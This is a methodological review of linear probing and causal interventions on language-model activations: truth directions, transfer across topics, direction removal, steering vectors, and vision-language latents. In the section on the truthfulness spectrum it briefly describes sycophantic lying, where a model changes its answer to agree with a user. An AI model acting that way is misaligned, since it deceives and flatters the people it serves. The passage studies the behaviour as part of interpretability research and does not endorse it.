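The similarity gaps offer a correction. If $g_G$ and $g_A$ are the gaps in inner products within geography and within arithmetic, and $g_{GA}$ is the gap over pairs from different topics, then

$$P=\frac{g_{GA}}{\sqrt{g_G\,g_A}}$$

For the true means, this equals the parallelism score. For real activations, leaving out each statement's product with itself removes the noise from the denominator on average, but the estimate still varies a lot. In the 4,096-direction example, the numerator (doubled, to make it a product of directions) averages 16 with a standard error of nearly 7. With 80 statements, the estimate could therefore suggest that the directions are related but couldn't distinguish a score of 0.5 from 1.

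### Language models on a reversal-learning task

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) turns the monkeys' task into text. In each trial, a model reads one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and answers left or right. A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. After 15 to 32 trials, the hidden context changes and every correct answer reverses. A model that has learned that the answers reverse together can switch the other three after one unexpected result, while a model that has learned each word separately has to relearn all four.

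They tested 11 open models, four from the Llama family and seven from Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model did 30 sessions. They called a session "inference-present" if the model did significantly better than chance on the first new word after the one that revealed the switch. Larger models tended to have a higher share of inference-present sessions, and this share had a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of model size.

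For the internal measures, they took activations just before the model answered, kept only correct trials, and grouped them by context, response and outcome. These eight conditions let them compute decoding accuracy, CCGP and the parallelism score in nearly the same way as Bernardi and colleagues. Values for context were higher in inference-present sessions:

| Context, just before the answer | Inference absent | Inference present |
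|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| CCGP | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| Parallelism score | 0.468 | 0.549 |

Zeng and Wang interpret this as a selective strengthening of the geometry rather than a general gain in readability. For the context variable, however, decoding accuracy rose more than CCGP. The comparison also mixes models, since large models supplied more of the inference-present sessions and the permutation test shuffled sessions without regard to model. Their analysis of mistakes is better evidence. Within inference-present sessions, context geometry was weaker on trials that the model got wrong, especially as measured by the parallelism score.

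They then fine-tuned the models on new sequences from the same task, with made-up words that didn't appear in the evaluation. The only objective was to predict responses and outcomes.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-present sessions | 16.2% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy on the first inference trial | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Decoding accuracy for context | 0.750 | 0.869 |
| CCGP for context | 0.591 | 0.666 |
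| Parallelism score for context | 0.481 | 0.638 |

This supports the claim that learning the task makes context both more decodable and more organised. It is uncertain how much more organised context becomes, because all three measures could have risen without any change in the true angles if fine-tuning had only enlarged the difference between contexts relative to the noise. After fine-tuning, the models showed inference in most sessions, but a probe still misclassified about a third of the trials in new conditions (CCGP of 0.666). Inference on this task may therefore not need a context direction that transfers well, at least on average over the layers.

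Those averages call for caution because cross-validated decoding accuracy for context in the lower layers was only 0.346 in inference-absent sessions. Accuracy shouldn't fall so far below 0.5 in a sound evaluation, so this result suggests an artefact in how the trials were sampled or split.

### Training a model to have parallel directions

Zeng and Wang also tried the reverse, fine-tuning the models with a loss that rewarded only parallel geometry and had no language-modelling term. For each batch, they grouped the activations into the eight conditions, computed the directions for context, response and outcome in each setting of the other two variables, and penalised angles between directions for the same variable. The share of inference-present sessions rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.63.

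The higher parallelism score after this training proves nothing, because the loss optimised something close to it. The change in behaviour is more interesting because the loss never rewarded correct answers. It shows that training on these internal directions can change the models' performance.

But it doesn't show that parallel geometry caused the improvement. The loss groups the activations using the true context of every trial, which the model is supposed to infer. The training may therefore have helped mainly by giving the models information about which trials belong together. Two controls would be useful here, but Zeng and Wang report neither. One would apply the same loss with shuffled context labels. The other would use the true labels to make the contexts decodable without making their directions parallel.

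Restricting the loss to different depths served as a partial control. The loss used the same labels at each depth, but it raised accuracy by 0.206 when applied to the higher layers and by only 0.048, which wasn't significant, when applied to the lower layers. Access to the labels is therefore not enough by itself to produce a significant gain. It could still explain the gain in the higher layers, where the models already had more usable information about context.

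### Truth in different layers

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) comes closest to the invented example among studies of truth probes. It uses statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "37 + 15 = 52", all ending in a full stop. Its main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per activation.

Probes could decode the truth of simple city statements almost perfectly from early in the network, but the truth of arithmetic statements became decodable only much later. A probe trained on geography would therefore fail on arithmetic at an early layer because that layer holds little decodable information about whether arithmetic statements are true. Transfer between topics is worth testing only at layers where a probe trained on the target topic succeeds.

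Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on city statements had an AUC near 0 on the same kind of statement with "not" in it. They classified nearly every true statement as false and nearly every false one as true. These layers probably represent whether the city and the country belong together. "Paris is not in Australia" is true, but Paris and Australia don't match. A probe with near-perfect accuracy on ordinary statements was probably detecting this match, which became clear only when it was tested on negated statements.

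In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and one that doesn't reverse explained about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse explained more. An earlier study had concluded from layer 12 alone that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues argue convincingly that layer 12 is halfway through a transition from the first direction to the second.

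### Are truth directions orthogonal?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue against a general truth direction in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They asked three language models questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the model's answer was correct.

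Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. One exception was the pair trained on the general-knowledge datasets TriviaQA and NQ. Their cosine similarity was above 0.7, and they did transfer between the two datasets. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and how well a probe transferred was 0.59. Probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh also did substantially worse than probes trained on the seventh, so more varied training data didn't solve the problem.

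The failed transfer is strong evidence, but some of the geometric evidence is weaker than the title implies. A cosine of 0.3 is far from orthogonal in 3,584 dimensions, where unrelated directions typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, although a low effective dimension would widen that range. Noise in the probes also lowers the cosines.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. But when several numbers carry similar information, which of them a sparse probe uses is almost arbitrary, so the overlap might be small even if the tasks shared a common direction. Separate clusters for the datasets in a plot don't rule out a common direction either. In the square, geography and arithmetic form separate clusters, yet a probe for truth transfers perfectly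 between them.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower cosines. It derived directions for correct answers from three benchmarks, on science questions, high-school biology and common misconceptions, in five models. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero. On some tasks, using the direction from the science questions to select answers gave worse results than using the model's own probabilities.

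### Looking for a shared direction

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that two tasks may share a direction even when probes fail to transfer between them, because a probe trained on one task may not find it. They propose that models have directions of every degree of generality. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts about fiction. They mostly failed on sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They also failed on a dataset whose prompts ask for dishonest statements.

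We can learn little about truth from the second failure. In that dataset, a true statement counts as a lie because it violates the user's expectation. A probe for literal truth should therefore get these labels backwards. Consistent with this, a probe trained on that dataset scored an AUC of only about 0.28 on the ordinary statements.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It did about as well in each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain, and they conclude that general truth directions exist.

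The tetrahedron shows why this evidence is weaker than it sounds. In that example, truth has the direction (1, 0, 1) in geography and an unrelated direction, (1, 0, -1), in arithmetic, yet a probe trained on both topics learns (1, 0, 0), which works for both. That direction exists, but it is the average of the two topic-specific directions and would not help with a third topic that used another one.

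Combining $k$ unrelated directions reduces the separation along their average by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. In the tetrahedron, accuracy falls from 97.7% with a separate probe for each topic to 92% with one probe for both. A joint probe that matches the separate ones is therefore some evidence of sharing, but only if the separate probes' scores are low enough for a drop to be visible. The separate probes here had AUCs above 0.95, so a drop could be hard to see. The good transfer among the five kinds of statement is more convincing evidence.

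Their geometric argument has a similar weakness. The Mahalanobis cosine, which weights directions by how much the test activations vary along them, explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine, which confirms that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide. But the Mahalanobis cosine of two probes equals the correlation between their scores on the test data. If one probe was trained for that test and is nearly perfect, its scores are close to the correct labels. The cosine then mostly measures how well the other probe does, so it can't explain why that probe succeeds.

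In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looks for a shared axis in 14 models without training a probe. He takes pairs of nearly identical statements, one true and one false, subtracts their activations and finds the direction that best accounts for the differences. This distinguishes the square from the tetrahedron because, if the differences are equally long, one direction accounts for all of them in the square but at most half in the tetrahedron. The abstract ends with a preregistered prediction about whether the arrangement extends from geography to categories such as arithmetic, where a model has to compute whether a statement is true.

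The evidence for a shared direction is strongest for short factual statements in middle or later layers. It is weaker for truths that require computation, and Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions fail there. Part of the disagreement probably arises because the probes predict different things. Azizian and colleagues studied whether a model's own answer was right, while the more positive results concern statements that the model reads. A probe for correct answers may rely on signs of difficulty or confidence, which could easily differ between biology questions and word problems.

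Further training can also change how well probes transfer. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying before Llama-70B's chat training and 0.62 afterwards.

### When a probe fails to transfer

A probe can fail on a new topic even if truth has the same direction there. Suppose the parallelism score is 1 and $\Delta$ is 4, but arithmetic statements as a whole are shifted 3 noise standard deviations towards "true" along the geography direction. The geography probe then labels almost every true arithmetic statement correctly but only 16% of the false ones. Its accuracy is 58%, but its AUC is 99.8% because only the threshold is wrong.

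Bernardi and colleagues describe this case as a parallelogram, in which each variable's coding directions are parallel, but the directions for different variables aren't at right angles. Subtracting each topic's mean corrects the resulting shift in the threshold. This doesn't require labels for the arithmetic statements, as long as about half of them are true. A shifted threshold can't explain the failures that Azizian and colleagues found, because they measured transfer by AUC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

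A change in the inputs can also lower the AUC. A weakly regularised probe may give large weights to directions in which geography statements hardly vary. If arithmetic statements vary widely along those directions, for instance because they contain numbers of very different sizes, that variation outweighs the truth signal in the probe's scores.

To find out what went wrong, the researcher can score the arithmetic statements along the geography direction and look at the mean and spread of the true and the false ones:

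| Scores for arithmetic, compared with geography | Accuracy | AUC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both means shifted the same way | Near 50% | High | Shifted threshold |
| Means equally far apart, much more spread | Low | Low | Changed inputs |
| Means coincide | Near 50% | Near 0.5 | Truth has another direction or isn't decodable |
| Means have swapped sides | Below 50% | Below 0.5 | The probe reads something that reverses between topics |

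If the spread is the problem, she can keep the geography means and replace the covariance matrix in the linear discriminant with one estimated from many unlabelled arithmetic statements. If the AUC recovers, the direction between the geography means was already usable for arithmetic. If the means coincide, she should train a probe on arithmetic statements and test it on held-out ones. If that probe succeeds, truth is decodable in arithmetic statements along a different direction. She should use the same number of training statements for both topics, because a direction estimated from too few statements is noisy and also transfers badly.

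Successful transfer also needs checking. If false statements contain more negations in both topics, a probe that detects "not" will transfer very well. So will a probe that detects familiarity, if true and false statements differ in familiarity in the same way in both topics. A high CCGP shows that the network consistently encodes something that separates the categories, but the surface baselines are still needed to identify it.

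### Typicality within a category

CCGP and the parallelism score treat a category as a label that an item has or lacks, but people also consider some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. A layer could separate birds from other animals perfectly without reflecting this difference. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) found that language models recover the boundaries of human categories but not typicality.

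To test for typicality, a researcher needs human ratings of how typical each item is. For birds, she can compute the cosine similarity between each bird's vector and the mean vector of the other birds, then correlate those similarities with the ratings. Leaving the bird itself out of the mean matters when there are few items. She should also check whether word frequency explains any correlation, because typical members of a category tend to have more common names.

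Researchers can also run transfer tests on graded properties. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had language models find paths through small branching trees. They trained one probe to predict the number of steps between two nodes and another to predict a node's depth. They trained the probes on trees with one or two levels below the root and tested transfer on trees with three or four.

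The predicted distances still correlated strongly with the true ones in the middle and later layers. The correlation for depth was only 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that a model can represent distance through the local relationship between two nodes, whereas representing depth requires a stable reference to the root.

The squared errors for distance grew considerably on the larger trees, even though the correlation stayed high. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale or offset of the predictions, much as AUC doesn't change when the threshold shifts, so a probe may rank distances correctly and still get their sizes wrong.

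## Testing whether the model uses the information

Suppose the probe in the invented example also passes the transfer tests, so that one direction separates true from false statements in both topics. The network may still not use that direction. For example, the next layer might multiply the activation by a weight matrix whose rows are all at right angles to the truth direction. A statement's score along that direction would then have no effect on later computation, but Cohen's d and the probe's accuracy would be the same as if the network used the direction.

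To find out whether the model uses the direction, the researcher has to change the activations while the model runs and see what happens to its output. She could put "This statement is:" after each statement and measure the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Retraining the model to have parallel directions, as Zeng and Wang did, can't replace this test because it changes the network she wants to understand.

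### Properties that are no help with the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set had about 70,000 sentence pairs, all with main verbs in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Another was the same size but had mixed tenses. They then trained a small neural network to predict the tense of other sentences from each network's sentence vectors.

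Probes decoded tense about equally well whether or not the network's training pairs varied in tense. In one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on mixed tenses, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe couldn't have done this by memorising words, because the words that signalled tense in its training data didn't appear in its test data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy was only 61% to 64%, but it still hardly differed between the two kinds of training.

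This doesn't quite prove that the networks ignored tense. A network trained only on past-tense sentences never had to learn to ignore tense, and might respond arbitrarily to a present-tense sentence. In another, more convincing experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to determine whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c into a random half of the strings, regardless of the correct answer, so a network whose answers depended on the c would have made mistakes. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Smaller networks did the task about as well but encoded the c less clearly, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information the task doesn't require.

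### Removing directions

If $\hat w$ is a direction of length 1, this operation removes it from an activation $h$:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Every statement now scores 0 along $\hat w$, and its components at right angles to $\hat w$ stay the same. For example, with $\hat w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $h=(5,\,10)$, the original score is 11 and $h$ becomes $(-1.6,\,1.2)$.

A score of 0 may be far from anything the model normally produces. If true statements score about 51 and false ones about 49, setting both to 0 could break the model for reasons unrelated to truth. Setting them to the average score of 50 avoids this. If the researcher trained the probe on scaled activations, she must also divide each weight by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation to get the direction in the original activations.

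The usual control, removing random directions, is weak in 4,096 dimensions because a random direction accounts for only 1/4,096 of the variation on average. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) therefore also removed random directions along which the activations varied about as much as they did along the probe's direction.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed many directions in turn:

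1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions it uses from all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always giving the most common label.
5. Pass the remaining activations to the rest of the model and measure its performance.

The experiments covered six grammatical properties in BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They changed BERT's final vectors, which hold 768 numbers each, just before the model turns them into words. BERT could see the words it had to name, so its accuracy was 94% before any information was removed.

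| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
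| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases, but removing that information didn't hurt word prediction. This result applies only to the last step, from final vector to word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, the two removals lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than the random removals did.

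There is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, since removing information about the 12 types lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by under 5. The evidence is much weaker for grammatical relations. Removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 of the 768 directions at random lowers it almost as much. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the true labels as extra input and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for the other properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

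### Adding a direction

The other basic intervention adds a vector $\theta$, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+\alpha\theta$$

If $\theta$ points from false to true and the model uses it, adding $\theta$ to the activations should make the model label false statements as true. Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disrupt a model, so the control is a random vector of the same length. A vector computed from shuffled labels is a stricter control, because it lies in directions along which the activations vary. The researcher should also check that the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

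Belinkov describes an early version of this test, in which researchers used a probe for whether a verb's subject was singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. The researchers concluded that probes can find information the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues found that probes don't always do so. Both conclusions can be right because the two studies tested different properties.

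### The best classifier can be a poor lever

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why the direction that best separates true statements from false ones may not be the best one to add to a model's activations. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Truth adds (1, 0) to the activation for a true statement and subtracts it from the activation for a false one. Another feature, such as familiarity, adds a varying multiple of (0.6, 0.8).

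A classifier with weights (0.8, -0.6) is at right angles to the second feature, familiarity, so familiarity doesn't affect its output and it makes no mistakes. Logistic regression will tend towards these weights. The difference of means is (2, 0), and familiarity does affect the output of a probe along it. If familiarity is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, that probe is right only 80% of the time.

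The two directions rank in the opposite order as interventions. Adding (2, 0) turns each false activation into the corresponding true one. Adding (1.28, -0.96), a multiple of the logistic weights, changes the classifier's score by the same amount. But it raises truth by 2 and also lowers familiarity by 1.2, so its effect on the output depends on what later layers do with both.

To test this in LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark first looked for where to intervene. They ran a model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and copied its activations, one position and layer at a time, into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. The model's verdict changed when they copied activations at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the model's answer. They then added their truth directions at the end of the statement. Some of the directions came from statements about cities,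 but the test statements were about the meanings of Spanish words.

An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

| Source of direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
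| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means had a much larger effect than the other probe, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger model, the effects of the two methods were much closer for the directions from cities.

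The difference-of-means vector may outperform the logistic regression vector partly because it is longer. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it moved the probe's score from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. Under this scaling, the difference-of-means vector is the full difference between the average true and false activations, and a vector in any other direction has that length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.5, the logistic regression vector is half as long and moves the activation a quarter as far along the difference of means. Repeating the comparison with vectors of equal length would show how much of the gap comes from direction.

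The last two rows are a reason to interpret these results cautiously. Their directions come from text that makes no factual claims and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word, yet the difference-of-means directions moved the 13B model's verdicts by 0.70 and 0.54. Among the Spanish statements, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability the model assigns to the text, so shifting one can look like shifting the other. Negated Spanish statements would make a better test because the correlation for them is -0.89.

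### Refitting the probe after removal

Researchers often remove only the probe's own direction and, if the effect is small, conclude that the model doesn't need the information. Jiang argues that this test is invalid because a new probe can usually still find the information afterwards.

Jiang trained five kinds of small network to track three things: whether a string has had an even or odd number of ones so far, the order of three objects as they swap places, and how deeply brackets are nested. Each network had four layers, with 128 numbers per activation. In one network on the odd-or-even task, a probe scored 98.7%, and a new probe trained after the first one's direction was removed scored 98.8%. With accuracy rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score after removal was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 trained networks.

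Jiang's explanation uses an activation that holds a label twice, as $(y, y)$. If the probe reads only the first copy, removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy. If the later layers read the first copy, the model fails even though the activation still contains the label. If they read the second, the model's output doesn't change even though it depends on the label.

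The proposed alternative is to remove directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did, use a new probe to check what information is left, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. On the first two tasks, the model had lost at most 4.9% of its above-chance accuracy when one direction was removed. It lost between 78% and 98% after repeated removal in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, and at most 3.9% after random removal.

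These large drops are less surprising than they seem, because in eight of the ten combinations Jiang removed the directions from the network's last layer, and the label was the answer to the task. The output step works almost like a linear probe on that layer, so if no linear probe can find the answer there, the model can hardly give it. The bracket results come from earlier layers and are more informative. Removing 32 directions from a transformer's first layer caused an 83% drop, compared with 4% for random directions.

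The removal was also often incomplete. For one network type on the odd-or-even task, a new probe still scored 86% after 100 removals, although the model had lost nearly all its accuracy. By Jiang's own argument, the model's loss of accuracy shows that it relied on the removed directions, but not that it needed the label itself.

The effect of removing a direction also depends on which direction is chosen. In the two-copy example, the difference of means points along both copies equally, so removing it deletes both. More generally, removing the difference of means makes the two category means equal. Every linear score then has the same average for true and false statements, and if the noise is normal and equal in both categories, no linear probe can beat chance. Removing directions found by logistic regression, as Jiang did, does not guarantee this.

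But the researcher can only remove an estimate of that difference. In the earlier example with 4,096 noisy directions and a distance of 4 between the means, removing the difference estimated from her 80 statements eliminates only about 7% of the true squared distance. The best possible accuracy on new statements would fall from 97.7% to 97.3%. If the model's answers didn't change, she would have learned almost nothing about whether it uses the information.

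She also needs new statements for the refitted probe. After she removes the difference in means computed from all 80 statements, any difference left in four folds has the opposite sign in the fifth. Cross-validation on the same statements would therefore tend to score below 50%, which could be mistaken for complete removal.

The layer with the best probe may not be the best place to intervene. Jiang retrained Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, on the bracket task. Probe accuracy peaked in the last layer, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

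### Latent states in a vision-language model

Some models that read both images and text generate a series of vectors, called latents, before they answer a question, with each latent fed back in as input. Training moves the latents closer to the model's vectors for the relevant part of the image. Researchers commonly judge the latents by their cosine similarity to those target vectors. This measure differs from the similarity gap, but it is also a mistake to treat it as evidence that the model uses the information.

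In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested them on 191 multiple-choice questions about details in images. They trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from a latent and from the state that enters the output layer when the model answers. They also set the latents to zero.

| Version | Cosine to target | Model accuracy | Probe on answer state | Probe on latent | Change after zeroing, in points |
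|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.555 | 70.2% | 69.1% | 32.5% | -2.6 |
| Noise added in training | 0.556 | 71.7% | 66.0% | 41.9% | -2.6 |
| Target loss dropped partway | 0.464 | 69.6% | 64.9% | 33.0% | -1.1 |
| Latents in two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | 50.2% | 35.6% | 0.0 |
| Latents in three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | 48.7% | 34.6% | +2.1 |

Cosine and accuracy had a correlation of -0.94 across the five versions, almost entirely because the two staged versions had the highest cosines and the lowest accuracy. Among the other three, accuracy rose slightly with cosine. The study is good evidence that a high cosine doesn't guarantee a good model, but five versions are too few to establish that raising the cosine generally makes models worse.

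The probes found little or nothing in the latents. Always guessing the most common answer would be correct for 71 of the 191 questions, or 37%, and only one latent probe beat that, by about one standard error. The probes did better on the answer state, as expected, since the model produces its answer from that state.

Zeroing the latents changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points, or five questions. Adding noise or substituting latents from another question never changed it by more than 4.2 points. So these models' accuracy barely depends on the contents of their latents, probably because the models still have direct access to the image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra training objective affected accuracy by changing the rest of the network, which is plausible given how much the versions differ. They also report that the gap between the two probes predicts how much each version relies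 on its latents, but that claim is based on accuracy changes of only a few questions.

### What each result supports

| Result | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removal does far more damage than matched random removals, and a new probe fails | The model needs the linearly decodable information at this layer | The removal also deleted something correlated with the label |
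| Removal does far more damage, but a new probe succeeds | Later layers rely on the removed directions | They may use those directions for something other than the label |
| Removal has no effect, and a new probe succeeds | Very little | Later layers may read another copy |
| Removal has no effect, and a new probe fails | The model can do without the linearly decodable information here | The label may survive in a nonlinear form or at other tokens |
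| Adding the vector shifts the output as predicted, and control vectors don't | The direction can influence the output | The model may not normally use it, or it may represent something correlated with the label |
| Adding the vector has no effect | This push, at this place, doesn't change the output | The push may be too small or in the wrong layer |

A null result is weak evidence mainly because networks often hold the same information in several places, sometimes in different activations. If the researcher changes only the last token's activation, later layers can still collect information about the statement from earlier tokens. Jiang found one network that still solved the odd-or-even task after 23 removals left a new probe with 51.4% accuracy, about chance. Perhaps the label survived in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

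She can make a null result more informative by also replacing the whole activation. If copying the activation from a true statement into the model's run on a false one doesn't change the model's verdict, no single direction in that activation is likely to matter much. If the verdict does change, the activation contains something the model uses, even if removing the probe's direction had no effect. Jiang found the latter in Mamba-130M, a 24-layer language model retrained on the odd-or-even task. In its second-to-last layer, replacing the activation moved the output 97.5% of the way to the other answer, but removing any single direction made no difference.
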